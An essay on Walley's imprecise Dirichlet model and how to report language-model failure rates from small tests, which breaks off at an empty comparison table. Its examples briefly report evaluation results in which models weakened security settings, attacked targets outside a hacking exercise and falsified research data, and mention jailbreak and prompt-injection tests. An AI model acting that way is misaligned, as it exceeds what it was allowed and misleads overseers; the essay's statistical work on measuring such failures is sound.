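# Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model and the reporting of language model failure rates from small tests

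## What does a small test tell us about how often a language model fails?

The imprecise Dirichlet model, published by the statistician Peter Walley in 1996, is a method for estimating how often an outcome occurs when there is little data and no well-founded expectation to start from. It uses a set of starting assumptions where other methods pick one, so it gives a lower and an upper bound. The simplest case has two outcomes, fail and pass, which fits a routine problem in evaluating large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents. A tester runs a model on a limited number of cases, counts the failures, and has to state how often it fails in general.

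A failure can be anything that a grader can mark yes or no, such as a wrong answer to a mathematics problem or a file that the model deleted without permission. The failure rate, θ, is the unknown long-run share of cases, drawn from a stated source, on which the model fails. θ has no definite meaning without a source, because a language model's failure rate on ordinary customer questions differs from its rate on prompts that professional attackers wrote.

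Suppose the tester runs n cases and sees x failures. The point estimate, a single number given for the failure rate, is usually x/n, so 0 failures in 100 runs gives an estimate of 0. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports such a result from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information from the model on none of 100 harmful queries, and on 2 of 100 "dual-use" ones, where the information has both harmless and harmful applications. The first result doesn't show that the model can never fail on a harmful query, and the point estimate doesn't indicate how far above zero the failure rate might be.

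### From a rate to a count

Answering that takes an assumption about how a failure rate produces a count of failures. The standard one is the binomial model, which treats each case as the toss of a biased coin that lands on "fail" with probability θ. The probability of exactly x failures in n cases is then

C(n, x) · θˣ · (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˣ

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to place x failures among n cases. For a clean run of 100 the expression shrinks to (1 − θ)¹⁰⁰. A language model that fails on 1% of cases has a 37% chance of getting through 100 of them without a failure. At a rate of 3% the chance is about 5%, and at 5% it is 0.6%. So a clean run is strong evidence against a rate of 5% and weak evidence against 1%. It hardly helps at all to tell 0.1% from 0.01%, since clean runs are the normal result at both.

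The binomial model makes two assumptions. One is that the cases are independent, so that once θ is known, the result on one gives no information about the others. Cases that share material often violate this assumption. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the example of reading tests that ask several questions about the same passage. If the passage is hard for a model, the model will tend to get several of those questions wrong. Safety tests have the same structure. For its test of influence operations (roughly, covert political manipulation), Anthropic generated ten conversations from each of sixteen scenarios. If all ten from a scenario always had the same result, the 160 conversations would give only as much information as sixteen.

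The other assumption is that the failure rate stays fixed throughout the test. The cases don't have to be equally hard. If the tester draws each case at random from the source, every draw has the same chance θ of producing a failure, however much the cases differ. The assumption fails if the rate changes during the test, for instance because a developer patches the model halfway through or an attacker learns from each refusal. Testers who want to know how much of a score comes from easy and hard items need a more detailed model. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue for models that explicitly estimate the difficulty of each item. For a plain count of failures, the binomial model is the usual starting point.

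### Why tests are small and often come out clean

One might hope to escape the problem by testing more. For simple questions with known answers that is cheap, and the older benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) run to hundreds or thousands of items. Tests of specialised work are much smaller. Bowyer and colleagues list several:

| Benchmark | What it contains | Size |
|---|---|---|
| CUAD | legal contracts with expert labels | 510 documents |
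| SWE-bench Verified | software problems | 500 |
| FrontierMath | research-level mathematics | about 300 |
| MLE Bench | machine-learning competitions | 75 |
| LiveBench | regularly refreshed tasks | about 55 per task |
| AIME | competition mathematics | 15 |

Cost is a large part of why tests are small. Law students and experienced attorneys labeled CUAD, at an estimated cost of two million dollars. A test's total size also overstates how much data there is for each result, because people usually want results by category. FrontierMath divides its problems into 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. Bowyer and colleagues argue that evaluators should treat such sub-tasks separately, because results from different sub-tasks do not come from the same distribution.

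Safety testing adds a second difficulty because failures are rare. Developers train their models against the failures they test for, so a test that once separated good models from bad ones ends up finding almost no failures. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in simulated workplaces the older GPT-5.6 Sol weakened security settings in 8.1% of cases and Astra in 0.0%. OpenAI also dropped two older tests of prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that the model reads) because recent models had saturated them.

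The most serious failures are even rarer. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff using Astra as the model, and an automated monitor flagged 34 of them (0.063%) for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. At that rate, about 94% of 100-task tests would produce no flags.

### How evaluations state their uncertainty

The classical way to express the uncertainty left by a test is a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over many repeated tests, produces intervals containing the true rate 95% of the time. For a test with 100 passes and no failures, we can find the upper limit by discarding every failure rate at which 100 passes in a row would happen less than one time in twenty. This rules out all rates above 2.95%, which is the 95% upper limit.

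Most published error bars come from a quicker formula, which takes the point estimate p = x/n and adds and subtracts

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

The formula relies on the central limit theorem (the "CLT" in the title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper), which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. With 0 failures, p and the square root are both 0, so the interval runs from 0 to 0 and suggests certainty just when a reader most needs a warning. When p is near 0 or 100%, the interval can also include impossible values, below 0 or above 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found both defects in real results from a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, and their simulations show that the formula performs poorly on small tests more generally.

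Many evaluations give no error bar. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks, published at leading conferences from 2018 to 2024, for *Measuring what Matters* (2025). Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in evaluation. The figure therefore describes academic practice up to 2024.

The system cards of 2026, in which developers describe the tests of a new model, vary in how well they report failure rates. A table of "violation rates" in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) lists the rate for plain harmful requests as 0.00, without an interval or the number of prompts. Any rate under half a percent rounds to 0.00, so the figure could stand for very different findings, such as no failures in 50 prompts or 4 in 1,000.

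Anthropic reports most rates with a margin, but gives none when the result is exactly 0% or 100%. For example, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% ± 0.73% of harmful requests. In extended conversations about child safety on Anthropic's consumer site, it behaved appropriately 100% of the time, with no margin. Another Claude model, Opus 5, scored 99% ± 2%, an interval that extends above 100%. The quick formula would produce both of these odd results. A margin of ± 2% also suggests a test of a few hundred conversations or fewer, and a perfect score on a test that size is still compatible with a failure rate of 1%.

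OpenAI prints 95% confidence intervals for one set of jailbreak tests, in which attackers try to talk the model out of its refusals. Elsewhere, the card reports zeros without intervals. In the workplace table's row on getting around restrictions, for example, three earlier models each have a rate of 0.4% and Astra has 0.0%. The table doesn't give counts. If each figure came from 500 cases, a model with a true failure rate of 0.4% would still show no failures about one time in seven, so the apparent improvement could be luck.

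The outside testers' results in the same card are more useful because they include counts. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises and watched for attacks on targets outside the exercise. It saw them in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. In a further 20,000 runs, where the prompt explained the harm that false data would do, Astra falsified no data. OpenAI gives no intervals for these results, but a reader can calculate any interval from x and n, which is impossible from "0.0%" alone.

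### Three ways of knowing nothing

A confidence interval describes how a procedure performs over many repetitions. Most readers want to know how probable it is, given this test, that the failure rate is below 1%, or what rate they should expect. Bayesian statistics can answer these questions, but the tester must first supply a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate before the test results come in. Updating the prior with the results gives the posterior, the distribution after them. A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability. People often read confidence intervals as if they were credible intervals, as Bowyer and colleagues note, but only a credible interval supports the statement "the rate lies in here with 95% probability".

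For failure rates the convenient priors are the beta distributions. Each has two positive numbers, a and b, and its height at θ is proportional to

θᵃ⁻¹ · (1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹

To update the beta prior, the tester multiplies its density by the binomial probability of the result, θˣ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˣ, leaving out the constant. The exponents add, which gives another beta distribution with a + x in place of a and b + n − x in place of b. The prior therefore acts like an imaginary earlier test in which the model failed a times and passed b times. The posterior mean is the share of failures in the two tests combined, (a + x)/(a + b + n), which is also the probability that the model fails the next case.

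How many imaginary results should someone put in who knows nothing? Statisticians have defended at least three answers.

The uniform prior has one imaginary failure and one imaginary pass, and it makes every failure rate θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. It is neutral about the failure rate of single calls, but not about the failure rate of a product that makes several calls. If a product calls the language model twice and breaks when either call fails, a uniform prior on θ implies a 71% probability that the product breaks more than half the time.

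Harold Jeffreys answered this complaint with a general rule for constructing priors that gives consistent results regardless of the scale used to measure the rate. For the binomial model, his rule adds half an imaginary failure and half an imaginary pass. The prior named after J. B. S. Haldane adds neither. It is flat on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of θ/(1 − θ), and it is appealing because the posterior mean equals x/n, so the prior seems to have no influence on the estimate. But the area under the prior's curve is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution. After a test without failures, the posterior has the same defect, and its "mean" of 0 is only the limit as a and b approach 0.

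Here is the posterior mean under each prior for four of the results above:

| Prior | Imaginary failures + passes | 0 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 36 in 100 | 17 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haldane | 0 + 0 | 0% | 2.00% | 36.00% | 0.170% |
| Jeffreys | ½ + ½ | 0.50% | 2.48% | 36.14% | 0.175% |
| Uniform | 1 + 1 | 0.98% | 2.94% | 36.27% | 0.180% |

The choice of prior hardly matters with 36 failures, or even 17, but with none the estimate depends heavily on it. After a clean run of 100, one tester would expect no failures in a million further queries of the same kind. A second, using Jeffreys' prior, would expect about 5,000, and a third, using the uniform prior, nearly 10,000. There is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 1.9% under Jeffreys' prior and below 2.9% under the uniform prior.

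Even in a bigger test, the priors still give different estimates in relative terms if there are no failures. After Apollo's 20,000 runs without a false label, the uniform prior gives a mean of 0.005%, Jeffreys' prior gives 0.0025%, and Haldane's prior still gives zero. The first two numbers are tiny, but one is still twice the other. The estimates get closer in relative terms as observed failures accumulate, which doesn't happen when a model has a good safety record.

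The choice of prior is harmless if the goal is only to rank models. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2026) recommend posterior estimates with credible intervals for comparing models on reasoning problems, and they prove that under a uniform prior the posterior mean ranks models in the same order as their plain average scores. But the choice matters when deciding whether a failure rate is below 0.7%, because after 100 runs without a failure, the posterior mean is below that threshold under Jeffreys' prior and above it under the uniform prior.

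Sometimes the tester has knowledge to base a prior on, such as long experience with a closely related model on the same kind of case. The tester can then defend the choice of prior, and others can examine the reasons. With a new model and a new kind of attack, there may be no such experience. Each of the standard priors has a respectable argument for it, but each gives a different estimate of the failure rate. What should the tester report when they can't defend choosing one prior over the others?

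## How does Walley's model turn a set of priors into two bounds?

Walley (1996) proposed that a tester in this position keep a family of priors instead of choosing one, update every prior with the same test results, and report the lowest and highest estimates. The family is infinite, but two short fractions give the extremes.

### The derivation

A beta prior with a imaginary failures and b imaginary passes can also be described by its strength and its mean, which are easier to use in the imprecise Dirichlet model (IDM). The prior strength, s = a + b, is the number of imaginary observations. The prior mean, t = a/(a + b), is the failure rate that someone with this prior expects before seeing any data. In this notation the prior is Beta(st, s(1 − t)). Jeffreys' prior has s = 1 and t = ½, and the uniform prior has s = 2 and t = ½.

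To use the IDM, the tester fixes s, usually at 1 or 2, and lets t take every value between 0 and 1. With s = 2, the set of priors includes the uniform prior, one for someone who expects failures in 1% of cases (0.02 imaginary failures and 1.98 imaginary passes), and one for someone who expects them in 99%.

After x failures in n cases, Bayes' rule turns each prior into Beta(x + st, n − x + s(1 − t)). Its mean is (x + st)/(n + s), which is a weighted average of the observed share and the prior mean:

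n/(n + s) · x/n + s/(n + s) · t

This average rises steadily with t, so its extremes lie at the two ends of the range. As t approaches 0, the posterior mean approaches the lower expectation, and as t approaches 1, it approaches the upper expectation:

lower: x/(n + s)  upper: (x + s)/(n + s)

Counting all s imaginary observations as passes gives the lower expectation, and counting them all as failures gives the upper. No prior in the set gives either value exactly, because t = 0 and t = 1 do not give proper beta distributions, but some priors come arbitrarily close.

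The gap between the bounds is s/(n + s). Before the test the bounds are 0 and 1, and s is the number of observations needed to halve that gap. The gap falls to one percentage point after 99s observations, which is 198 cases when s = 2. Because the gap doesn't depend on how many cases fail, a tester can work out in advance how many cases a given gap requires. Martin (2022) notes in *Imprecise-Probabilistic Foundations of Statistics* that both bounds also converge on the true rate as n grows.

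### A bag of marbles and a clean test

Walley introduced the model with a puzzle, which Bernard (2006) repeats in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*. A closed bag contains coloured marbles, but you don't know what the colours are or how many there are. You are asked for the probability that the first marble drawn will be red. Six draws then come out blue, green, blue, blue, green and red, and you are asked for the probability of red on a future draw.

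Before the draws, the model's bounds for red are 0 and 1 for any value of s. After one red in six draws, s = 2 gives bounds of 1/8 and 3/8 (0.125 and 0.375), and s = 1 gives 1/7 and 2/7. A uniform prior gives a single number that depends on how the colours are listed. It is 2/8 if the list is "red" and "not red", 2/9 if it is red, blue and green, and 2/10 if someone adds "any other colour". The IDM bounds are the same for all three lists.

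The same formulas apply to tests of language models:

| Failures | Observed share | Bounds with s = 1 | Bounds with s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 100 | 0% | 0% to 0.99% | 0% to 1.96% |
| 2 in 100 | 2% | 1.98% to 2.97% | 1.96% to 3.92% |
| 36 in 100 | 36% | 35.6% to 36.6% | 35.3% to 37.3% |
| 17 in 10,000 | 0.170% | 0.170% to 0.180% | 0.170% to 0.190% |
| 0 in 20,000 | 0% | 0% to 0.005% | 0% to 0.010% |

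After 100 trials with no failures, the standard priors gave estimates of 0%, 0.50% and 0.98%. All three lie inside the bounds for s = 2, as does the 0.7% threshold, which falls between the estimates from Jeffreys' prior and the uniform prior. A tester who uses the IDM with s = 2 would therefore report that the test doesn't settle whether the expected failure rate is below 0.7%.

As with the single priors, the relative gap between the bounds shrinks only as failures accumulate. With s = 2, the upper bound is 12% higher than the lower one after 17 failures, but if a test finds no failures, the lower bound is 0 however long the test is.

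In the row for 36 failures in 100, the bounds of 35.3% and 37.3% apply only to the posterior mean, which is the probability that the next case fails. The failure rate itself could easily be anywhere from about 27% to 46%. To express that uncertainty, the tester needs one of the wider intervals that the model also provides.

### Two probabilities for one event

Most accounts of probability give an event one probability for a given person at a given time. Walley's *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems* (1996) argues for allowing two, starting from betting. Bayesians usually interpret a probability as a fair betting rate, so someone who gives an event a probability of 30% is willing to bet on it at any rate below 30% and against it at any rate above. Walley calls the assumption that a person always has one such rate the "Bayesian dogma of precision" and finds none of the arguments for it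 compelling.

Without that assumption, each person has two rates, a lower probability and an upper probability. They will bet on the event at any rate below the lower probability and against it at any rate above the upper probability. At rates in between, the theory doesn't determine what they should do, and either choice may be reasonable.

Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the next case fails, and the stakes are small enough that each dollar is worth the same to the bettor. After 100 cases with no failures, a tester who follows the IDM with s = 2 would sell the ticket for anything above $1.96 and would not commit to buying it at any price. A tester with a uniform prior would sell it at 99 cents and buy it at 97 cents, despite having seen no failures.

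Walley also uses betting to define a standard of consistency, which he calls coherence. It rules out any combination of acceptable bets that is certain to lose money. For example, someone whose lower probabilities were 60% for a failure and 60% for a pass would pay almost $60 for a ticket on each, and so almost $120 for a pair that pays exactly $100. Coherence also requires all of a person's betting rates, before and after the data, to be consistent with one another. A theorem in Walley's 1991 book guarantees that the IDM's bounds are coherent, because each prior is a proper distribution and the tester updates each by Bayes' rule.

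A failure test has one real unknown, the failure rate θ, but the lower and upper expectations describe what a tester should be willing to bet about the next case. Walley warns against treating these bounds as limits on one correct but hidden probability. In most problems, Walley argues, no such probability exists, and the betting interpretation doesn't need one. Walley also rejects the common objection that giving two numbers takes twice as much precision as giving one. For example, historians can say that Aristotle lived between 400 and 300 BC without being able to name a single date that would represent his life.

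### Why ignorance needs a set of priors

Walley argues for a set of priors because, in his view, no single prior can adequately represent ignorance. If the standard priors all look arbitrary, finding a better single prior would not solve the problem.

In *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry*, De Cooman and Miranda (2008) use two coins to explain part of the problem. You know that one is fair, but you know nothing about the other, which may be heavily loaded or have two heads. With either coin, you have no reason to treat heads and tails differently, so by the symmetry principle your probabilities should stay the same if someone swaps the labels. The only single probability that satisfies this principle is 50%, so a single probability makes your beliefs about the two coins look identical.

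Yet the fair coin and the unknown coin lead to different behaviour. Suppose you can bet a euro on either heads or tails, winning a euro if you are right and losing one if you are wrong. With the fair coin you are indifferent, so you would exchange one bet for the other if someone added a cent. With the unknown coin you have no reason to prefer either bet, and an extra cent need not change that. De Cooman and Miranda call this indecision, and argue that a single prior forces people to act as if they were indifferent.

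The problem remains after data are collected. Bernard points out that under any symmetric prior the probability of heads is 50% before the first toss and still 50% after 100 heads and 100 tails. The IDM bounds with s = 2 narrow from 0 and 100% to 49.5% and 50.5%, which shows how much we have learned from the tosses.

On the betting interpretation, symmetry applies to the set of priors as a whole. Swapping the labels exchanges the prior with mean t for the one with mean 1 − t, which is also in the set. If the set instead contained a hidden correct prior, symmetry would have to apply to that prior. The only symmetric prior of strength s has t = ½, so the set would shrink to that one prior.

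Walley's other requirement for ignorance is the embedding principle, under which the prior probability of an event should not depend on the list of possibilities in which the event appears. The uniform prior violates this principle because it assigns probability ½ to the first marble being red when the list is "red" and "not red", but ⅓ when the list is "red", "blue" and "green".

Coherence, symmetry and embedding together require the lower and upper probabilities of a failure to be 0 and 1. To see why, suppose we divide the passes into many kinds, so that there are k possible outcomes and "fail" is one of them. Symmetry gives all k outcomes the same lower probability. Coherence requires these lower probabilities to add up to at most 1, so each is at most 1/k. Embedding requires the lower probability of a failure to be the same for every k, however large, so it must be 0. Dividing the failures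 in the same way shows that the lower probability of a pass is also 0, so the upper probability of a failure is 1.

Statisticians call such bounds vacuous, because they exclude nothing. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) recounts Walley's proof that the vacuous model is the only coherent one that satisfies both principles, and that it is useless for learning from data. If beliefs about the failure rate are vacuous before the test, they remain vacuous after it, whatever the results.

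The set of all possible priors includes one that puts all its probability on a failure rate of exactly 99%. At that rate, 100 tests without a failure are almost impossible, but not strictly impossible, so Bayes' rule leaves this prior unchanged. Other priors put all their probability on 99.9%, or on rates even closer to 100%, so the upper bound stays at 1.

### Near-ignorance

Walley's solution is to be vacuous about the next outcome but not about everything. He called this state near-ignorance, and the IDM is its best-known example. Before any data, its bounds on the next case are 0 and 1, so it satisfies symmetry and embedding. But its priors all have the same modest strength, which excludes priors too strong for the data to move much. The set includes a prior with a mean of 99%, but with s = 2 that prior has the weight of only two observations, and after 100 passes its mean has fallen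 to 1.94%.

Because the model excludes extremely confident priors, it does contain some beliefs about the failure rate. Piatti and colleagues illustrate this with the product of two outcomes' chances, which is θ(1 − θ) for a pass-or-fail test with failure rate θ. This product can be as large as 0.25, so someone in complete ignorance would have to allow an expected value that high. Under the IDM, the expected value can't exceed s/(4(s + 1)), which is about 0.17 for s = 2.

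For s = 2, the restriction means that every prior in the set gives a probability of at least ⅔ that the first two cases have the same result. If the failure rate were known to be 50%, this probability would be ½. The model therefore favours sources that mostly fail or mostly pass. This assumption seems mild for safety tests, where failures are rare, but the tester still makes it before seeing any data.

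The value of s determines where the model falls between two extremes. As s approaches 0, the bounds close in on x/n, the answer from Haldane's prior. As s grows without limit, they widen toward 0 and 1 for any finite amount of data. Bernard says that "you learn too quickly" at the first extreme and "you never learn anything" at the second.

Walley's 1991 book already included imprecise beta models for two outcomes, in which both s and t range over intervals that the user sets. The 1996 paper extended the approach to any number of outcomes and applied it to data from trials that compared two treatments for newborns with heart and lung failure. In 1999, Walley and Bernard showed that the same bounds for future cases can be derived without referring to an unknown rate, as long as the order of the cases carries no information. In 2005, Bernard published a survey of the model and its uses.

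A tester with prior knowledge can still restrict t. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), which deals with single faults that disable several parts of a system at once, sets out this general version, with limits on both s and t. If experience with earlier models justifies a prior mean of at most 10%, then 100 tests without a failure, with s = 2, give an upper bound of 0.2/102, or about 0.20%, instead of 1.96%. This tenfold reduction comes entirely from the tester's assumption about earlier models, so a report that uses such a limit should give the reasons for it.

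### What happens when failures come in several kinds

Suppose a coding agent passes 100 tests without a failure, and three testers record the results on different log sheets. The first sheet has a single box for failures. The second has three, for deleting files, leaking passwords and weakening security settings. The third has nine, each for a different kind of failure. It would be strange if the testers' estimates of the total failure rate depended on how many kinds of failure their sheets listed.

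With several outcomes, the Dirichlet distribution takes the place of the beta. It has a prior mean tᵢ for each outcome i, all the means add up to 1, and outcome i gets stᵢ of the s imaginary observations. A set of chances θ₁, …, θₖ has a prior density proportional to

θ₁^(st₁ − 1) · θ₂^(st₂ − 1) · … · θₖ^(stₖ − 1)

To update this prior, the tester again adds the observed counts to the imaginary ones. The uniform prior puts one imaginary observation in every category and Jeffreys' prior puts half of one there. A further prior, from Perks in 1947, spreads a single observation evenly over all categories. Here are the estimates of the total failure rate after 100 passes:

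| Kinds of failure on the sheet | Uniform | Jeffreys | Perks | IDM, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98% | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0% to 1.96% |
| 3 | 2.88% | 1.47% | 0.74% | 0% to 1.96% |
| 9 | 8.18% | 4.29% | 0.89% | 0% to 1.96% |

Under the uniform prior, adding eight empty boxes to the sheet makes the agent look eight times worse. Someone who wanted it to look better could divide the passes into more boxes instead. With enough boxes, the uniform prior and Jeffreys' prior can both give any estimate from almost 0 to almost 100%. The total strength of Perks' prior doesn't grow with the number of boxes, so its estimate stays between 0 and 0.99%. Bernard notes that these are the IDM bounds for s = 1.

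The IDM bounds on the total failure rate stay the same however a sheet divides failures into kinds, provided that the tester uses the same s for every sheet. Merging categories in a Dirichlet distribution gives another Dirichlet distribution with the same total strength, and the merged category gets the sum of the parts. The IDM already includes every way of dividing s imaginary observations among the categories, so the combined share of all kinds of failure can be anything from none of the s observations to all of them. The bounds for the total are therefore x/(n + s) and (x + s)/(n + s), where x is the number of failures of all kinds in n tests.

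Walley called this requirement the representation invariance principle. It extends the embedding principle from prior probabilities to conclusions drawn after seeing the data, and it was a main reason he chose Dirichlet priors. Dirichlet priors are also easy to update, and mixtures of them can approximate any other prior.

Under the last principle, the likelihood principle, the data should affect conclusions only through the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed results as a function of the failure rate. For x failures in n cases, this function has the same shape whether the tester planned to run n cases or to stop at the x-th failure, so the choice of plan shouldn't affect the conclusions.

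In classical tests, the rule for when to stop testing can change the conclusion. Bernard gives an example with eight passes and two failures, where the question is whether the pass rate is above 50%. If the plan was to run ten cases, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this good if the pass rate were only 50%) is 5.5%. If the plan was to stop at the second failure, it is 2.0%. With the usual 5% cut-off, a researcher would conclude that the pass rate is above 50% only if the plan was to stop at the second failure.

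Jeffreys' rule has this problem too, because its prior depends on the design of the test. The prior adds half a failure and half a pass for a test with a fixed number of cases, but half a pass and no failures for a test that stops at a set number of failures. The IDM uses the same set of priors for both designs.

Bernard's comparison of the candidates comes out as follows:

| Principle | Uniform | Jeffreys | Perks | Haldane | IDM |
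|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | satisfies | satisfies | satisfies | satisfies | satisfies |
| Embedding | breaks | breaks | breaks | satisfies | satisfies |
| Representation invariance | breaks | breaks | breaks | satisfies | satisfies |
| Likelihood | satisfies | breaks | satisfies | satisfies | satisfies |
| Coherence | satisfies | satisfies | satisfies | breaks | satisfies |

Haldane's prior fails only the coherence requirement on this list, because it is not a proper distribution. But it is the worst of the four priors for small tests, because after a single red marble it gives a probability of 1 that the next marble is red.

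### Criticisms of the model

The Royal Statistical Society's journal printed Walley's paper with comments from other statisticians, including Frank Coolen, who later developed a rival method with Thomas Augustin. *Learning from multinomial data* (Coolen and Augustin, 2005) lists the main complaints from that discussion. Several discussants thought the model was not cautious enough, which is surprising because its purpose is caution.

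One complaint was that the lower bound rises too fast. If the first marble is red, the lower probability that the second is also red is 1/(1 + s), which is ½ for s = 1 and ⅓ for s = 2. With s = 1, someone who has seen one marble from an unknown bag should accept almost any bet at better than even odds that the next has the same colour, which many people would hesitate to do. The same applies to a language model that fails the first case of a test. But the effect shrinks quickly as the number of cases grows. One failure in 100 cases gives a lower bound of about 1%, which few testers would find rash.

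The discussants also objected that the bounds for a category depend only on its own count and the total number of draws. The model therefore gives the same bounds for "a colour nobody has seen yet" whether the earlier draws from the bag produced one colour or ten. It also gives the same bounds for drawing one specific new colour, such as purple, as for drawing any new colour at all.

The bounds can also be interpreted without Dirichlet distributions. A user who trusts the observed frequency but makes a small allowance for contamination could give the observed share x/n a weight of n/(n + s) and let the remaining weight go to any share from 0 to 1. The lowest and highest results are Walley's bounds.

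Walley had mentioned some of the disadvantages himself and shared the concern about them. He ended the paper by challenging other researchers to develop other methods and publish their numerical answers. But representation invariance requires the bounds for red to stay the same when someone merges or splits the other colours, so the bounds can't depend on how many other colours there are. Walley could not have removed that complaint without giving up representation invariance.

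Coolen and Augustin do give it up. Their method represents the unknown source as a wheel with a spinning arrow, where each category has one segment of unknown size. The n observations divide the wheel into n equal slices, and the next observation is equally likely to fall in any of them. Because each category has only one segment, a slice between two observations of the same category must belong to that category. The slices at the edges of a segment may or may not belong to it, so the method gives a lower and an upper probability.

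When one of six marbles drawn is red, the wheel gives red a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/6. A category's lower probability stays at 0 until the category has occurred twice, which addresses the complaint about the second marble. After 100 tests with no failures, the wheel gives an upper probability of 1% for a failure, close to the IDM's 0.99% with s = 1.

The two methods treat categories differently. Suppose 100 cases include two failures. If the log sheet has one box for all failures, the wheel gives 1% to 3%. If the two failures are of different kinds and the sheet lists them separately, it gives 0% to 3%. Coolen and Augustin defend this difference, arguing that a more detailed description of the data allows more detailed conclusions but leaves less information about each category, much as a statistical model with more parameters fits better but predicts worse.

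This argument isn't persuasive for a total failure rate. The tester chooses the boxes on the sheet, and a developer who could lower a reported bound by dividing failures more finely would have a reason to do so. Walley's principle prevents this by requiring the bounds to stay the same however the failures are divided.

The criticism is much stronger when the question is whether a model will fail in a way nobody has seen before. Suppose two tests each find ten failures in 100 cases, all of the same kind in the first test and all of different kinds in the second. The second test gives far more reason to expect a new kind of failure. With s = 2, the IDM's upper probability for a new kind of failure is 1.96% after either test. With Coolen and Augustin's wheel, the upper probability of a new kind of outcome is 2% after the first test and 11% after the second.

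## Which of the model's intervals should a report give?

The bounds x/(n + s) and (x + s)/(n + s) are limits on the posterior mean. Each prior in the set leads to a posterior distribution, from which a tester can also calculate a credible interval, the probability that the failure rate is below 1%, or the probability that the next thousand cases all pass. The IDM gives a lower and an upper value for each of these.

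Walley (1996), in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, analysed the bag of marbles in several of these ways, and Lee recalculates the results in a guide to an R package. With s = 1, the probability of red on the next draw was between 14% and 29%. From the same six draws, a 95% credible interval for the long-run share of red runs from 0.8% to 58%, and the probability of no red marbles in six further draws is between 23% and 50%. All these ranges are correct, but they bound different quantities, and a reader can easily mistake an unlabelled one for another.

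*PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno et al., 2026) tested whether language models adapt their answers when the prompt describes the user's state, such as how focused or steady the person is. Human raters also checked 360 cases for breaches of a minimum safety standard. In one scenario, the user suddenly feels weak on one side of the body and has trouble speaking, and the model fails if it suggests waiting until tomorrow or driving to get help. Claude Sonnet 5 failed 3 of its 90 cases. The calculations below use this result and treat the 90 cases as independent, which probably understates the uncertainty because the study had only 30 scenarios.

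### The probability that the next case fails

After 3 failures in 90 cases, the lower and upper expectations with s = 1 are 3/91 and 4/91, or 3.3% and 4.4%. With s = 2, they are 3.3% and 5.4%. For either s, the lower and upper expectations bound the probability that the next case fails, so they are the right figures for a decision about that case.

Suppose a failure costs $1,000 to fix, and a human checker would catch every failure. With s = 1, the expected loss on an unchecked case is between $33 and $44. Paying the checker $20 per case is worthwhile under every prior in the set, and paying $50 is worthwhile under none. Paying $40 is worthwhile under some priors but not others, so the test result doesn't determine whether to pay it. The same reasoning applies to 1,000 cases if the costs add up, because the expected number of failures is between 33 and 44.

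Claims about the failure rate itself need a different output. According to Hutter's *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009), Walley suggested using lower expectations for decisions and lower probabilities for inference, meaning conclusions about the unknown rate. *Using imprecise probabilities to address the questions of inference and decision* (2002) makes the same distinction in medicine. In a clinical trial, the scientific question is which treatment has the greater chance of success, and the decision question is whether the evidence already favours one treatment enough that the next patient should ask for it instead of accepting a random assignment.

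In that paper's simulations, a trial method built around the decision question needed fewer patients than conventional designs and was still good at detecting real differences. But it also had a high rate of false positives, finding a difference where none existed. The paper argues that these errors don't matter in some circumstances, since a patient loses nothing by picking either of two equally good treatments. That argument doesn't apply to a safety report, because readers will rely on its claims about the rate.

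### Why the expectation bounds are not error bars

If a report says "failure rate: 3.3% to 4.4%", most readers will take the range as an error bar that probably contains the true rate. To check this, suppose the true failure rate is 5% and testers repeatedly run 90 cases. With s = 1, a test with x failures produces the range x/91 to (x + 1)/91. Since 5% of 91 is 4.55, the range contains 5% only when x is 4, which has a binomial probability of 19%. With s = 2, the range contains 5% when x is 3 or 4, which happens 36% of the time.

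So a range that looks like a 95% interval would miss the true rate in about four tests out of five with s = 1, and in nearly two out of three with s = 2.

A larger test makes the coverage worse. With s = 1 and a true rate of 5%, coverage falls to about 6% for 900 cases and 2% for 9,000. The gap between the bounds shrinks as 1/n, while, as Hutter notes, the spread of each posterior shrinks only as 1/√n. The observed share typically differs from the true rate by about 2.3 percentage points at 90 cases, about twice the 1.1-point gap, and by 0.23 points at 9,000 cases, about twenty times the gap.

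Raising s is a poor remedy. With s = 8, the bounds for 3 failures in 90 would be 3.1% and 11.2%, but intervals calculated this way would still contain a true rate of 5% only 53% of the time. The extra imaginary results raise the upper bound a lot when counted as failures but hardly lower the lower bound when counted as passes. The lower bound is still above 5% whenever a test produces five or more failures.

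The mistake is especially tempting when a report compares models. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues tested four models on 90 cases each. Here are both kinds of interval for all four, with s = 1:

| Model | Failures in 90 | Lower and upper expectation | Widest 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
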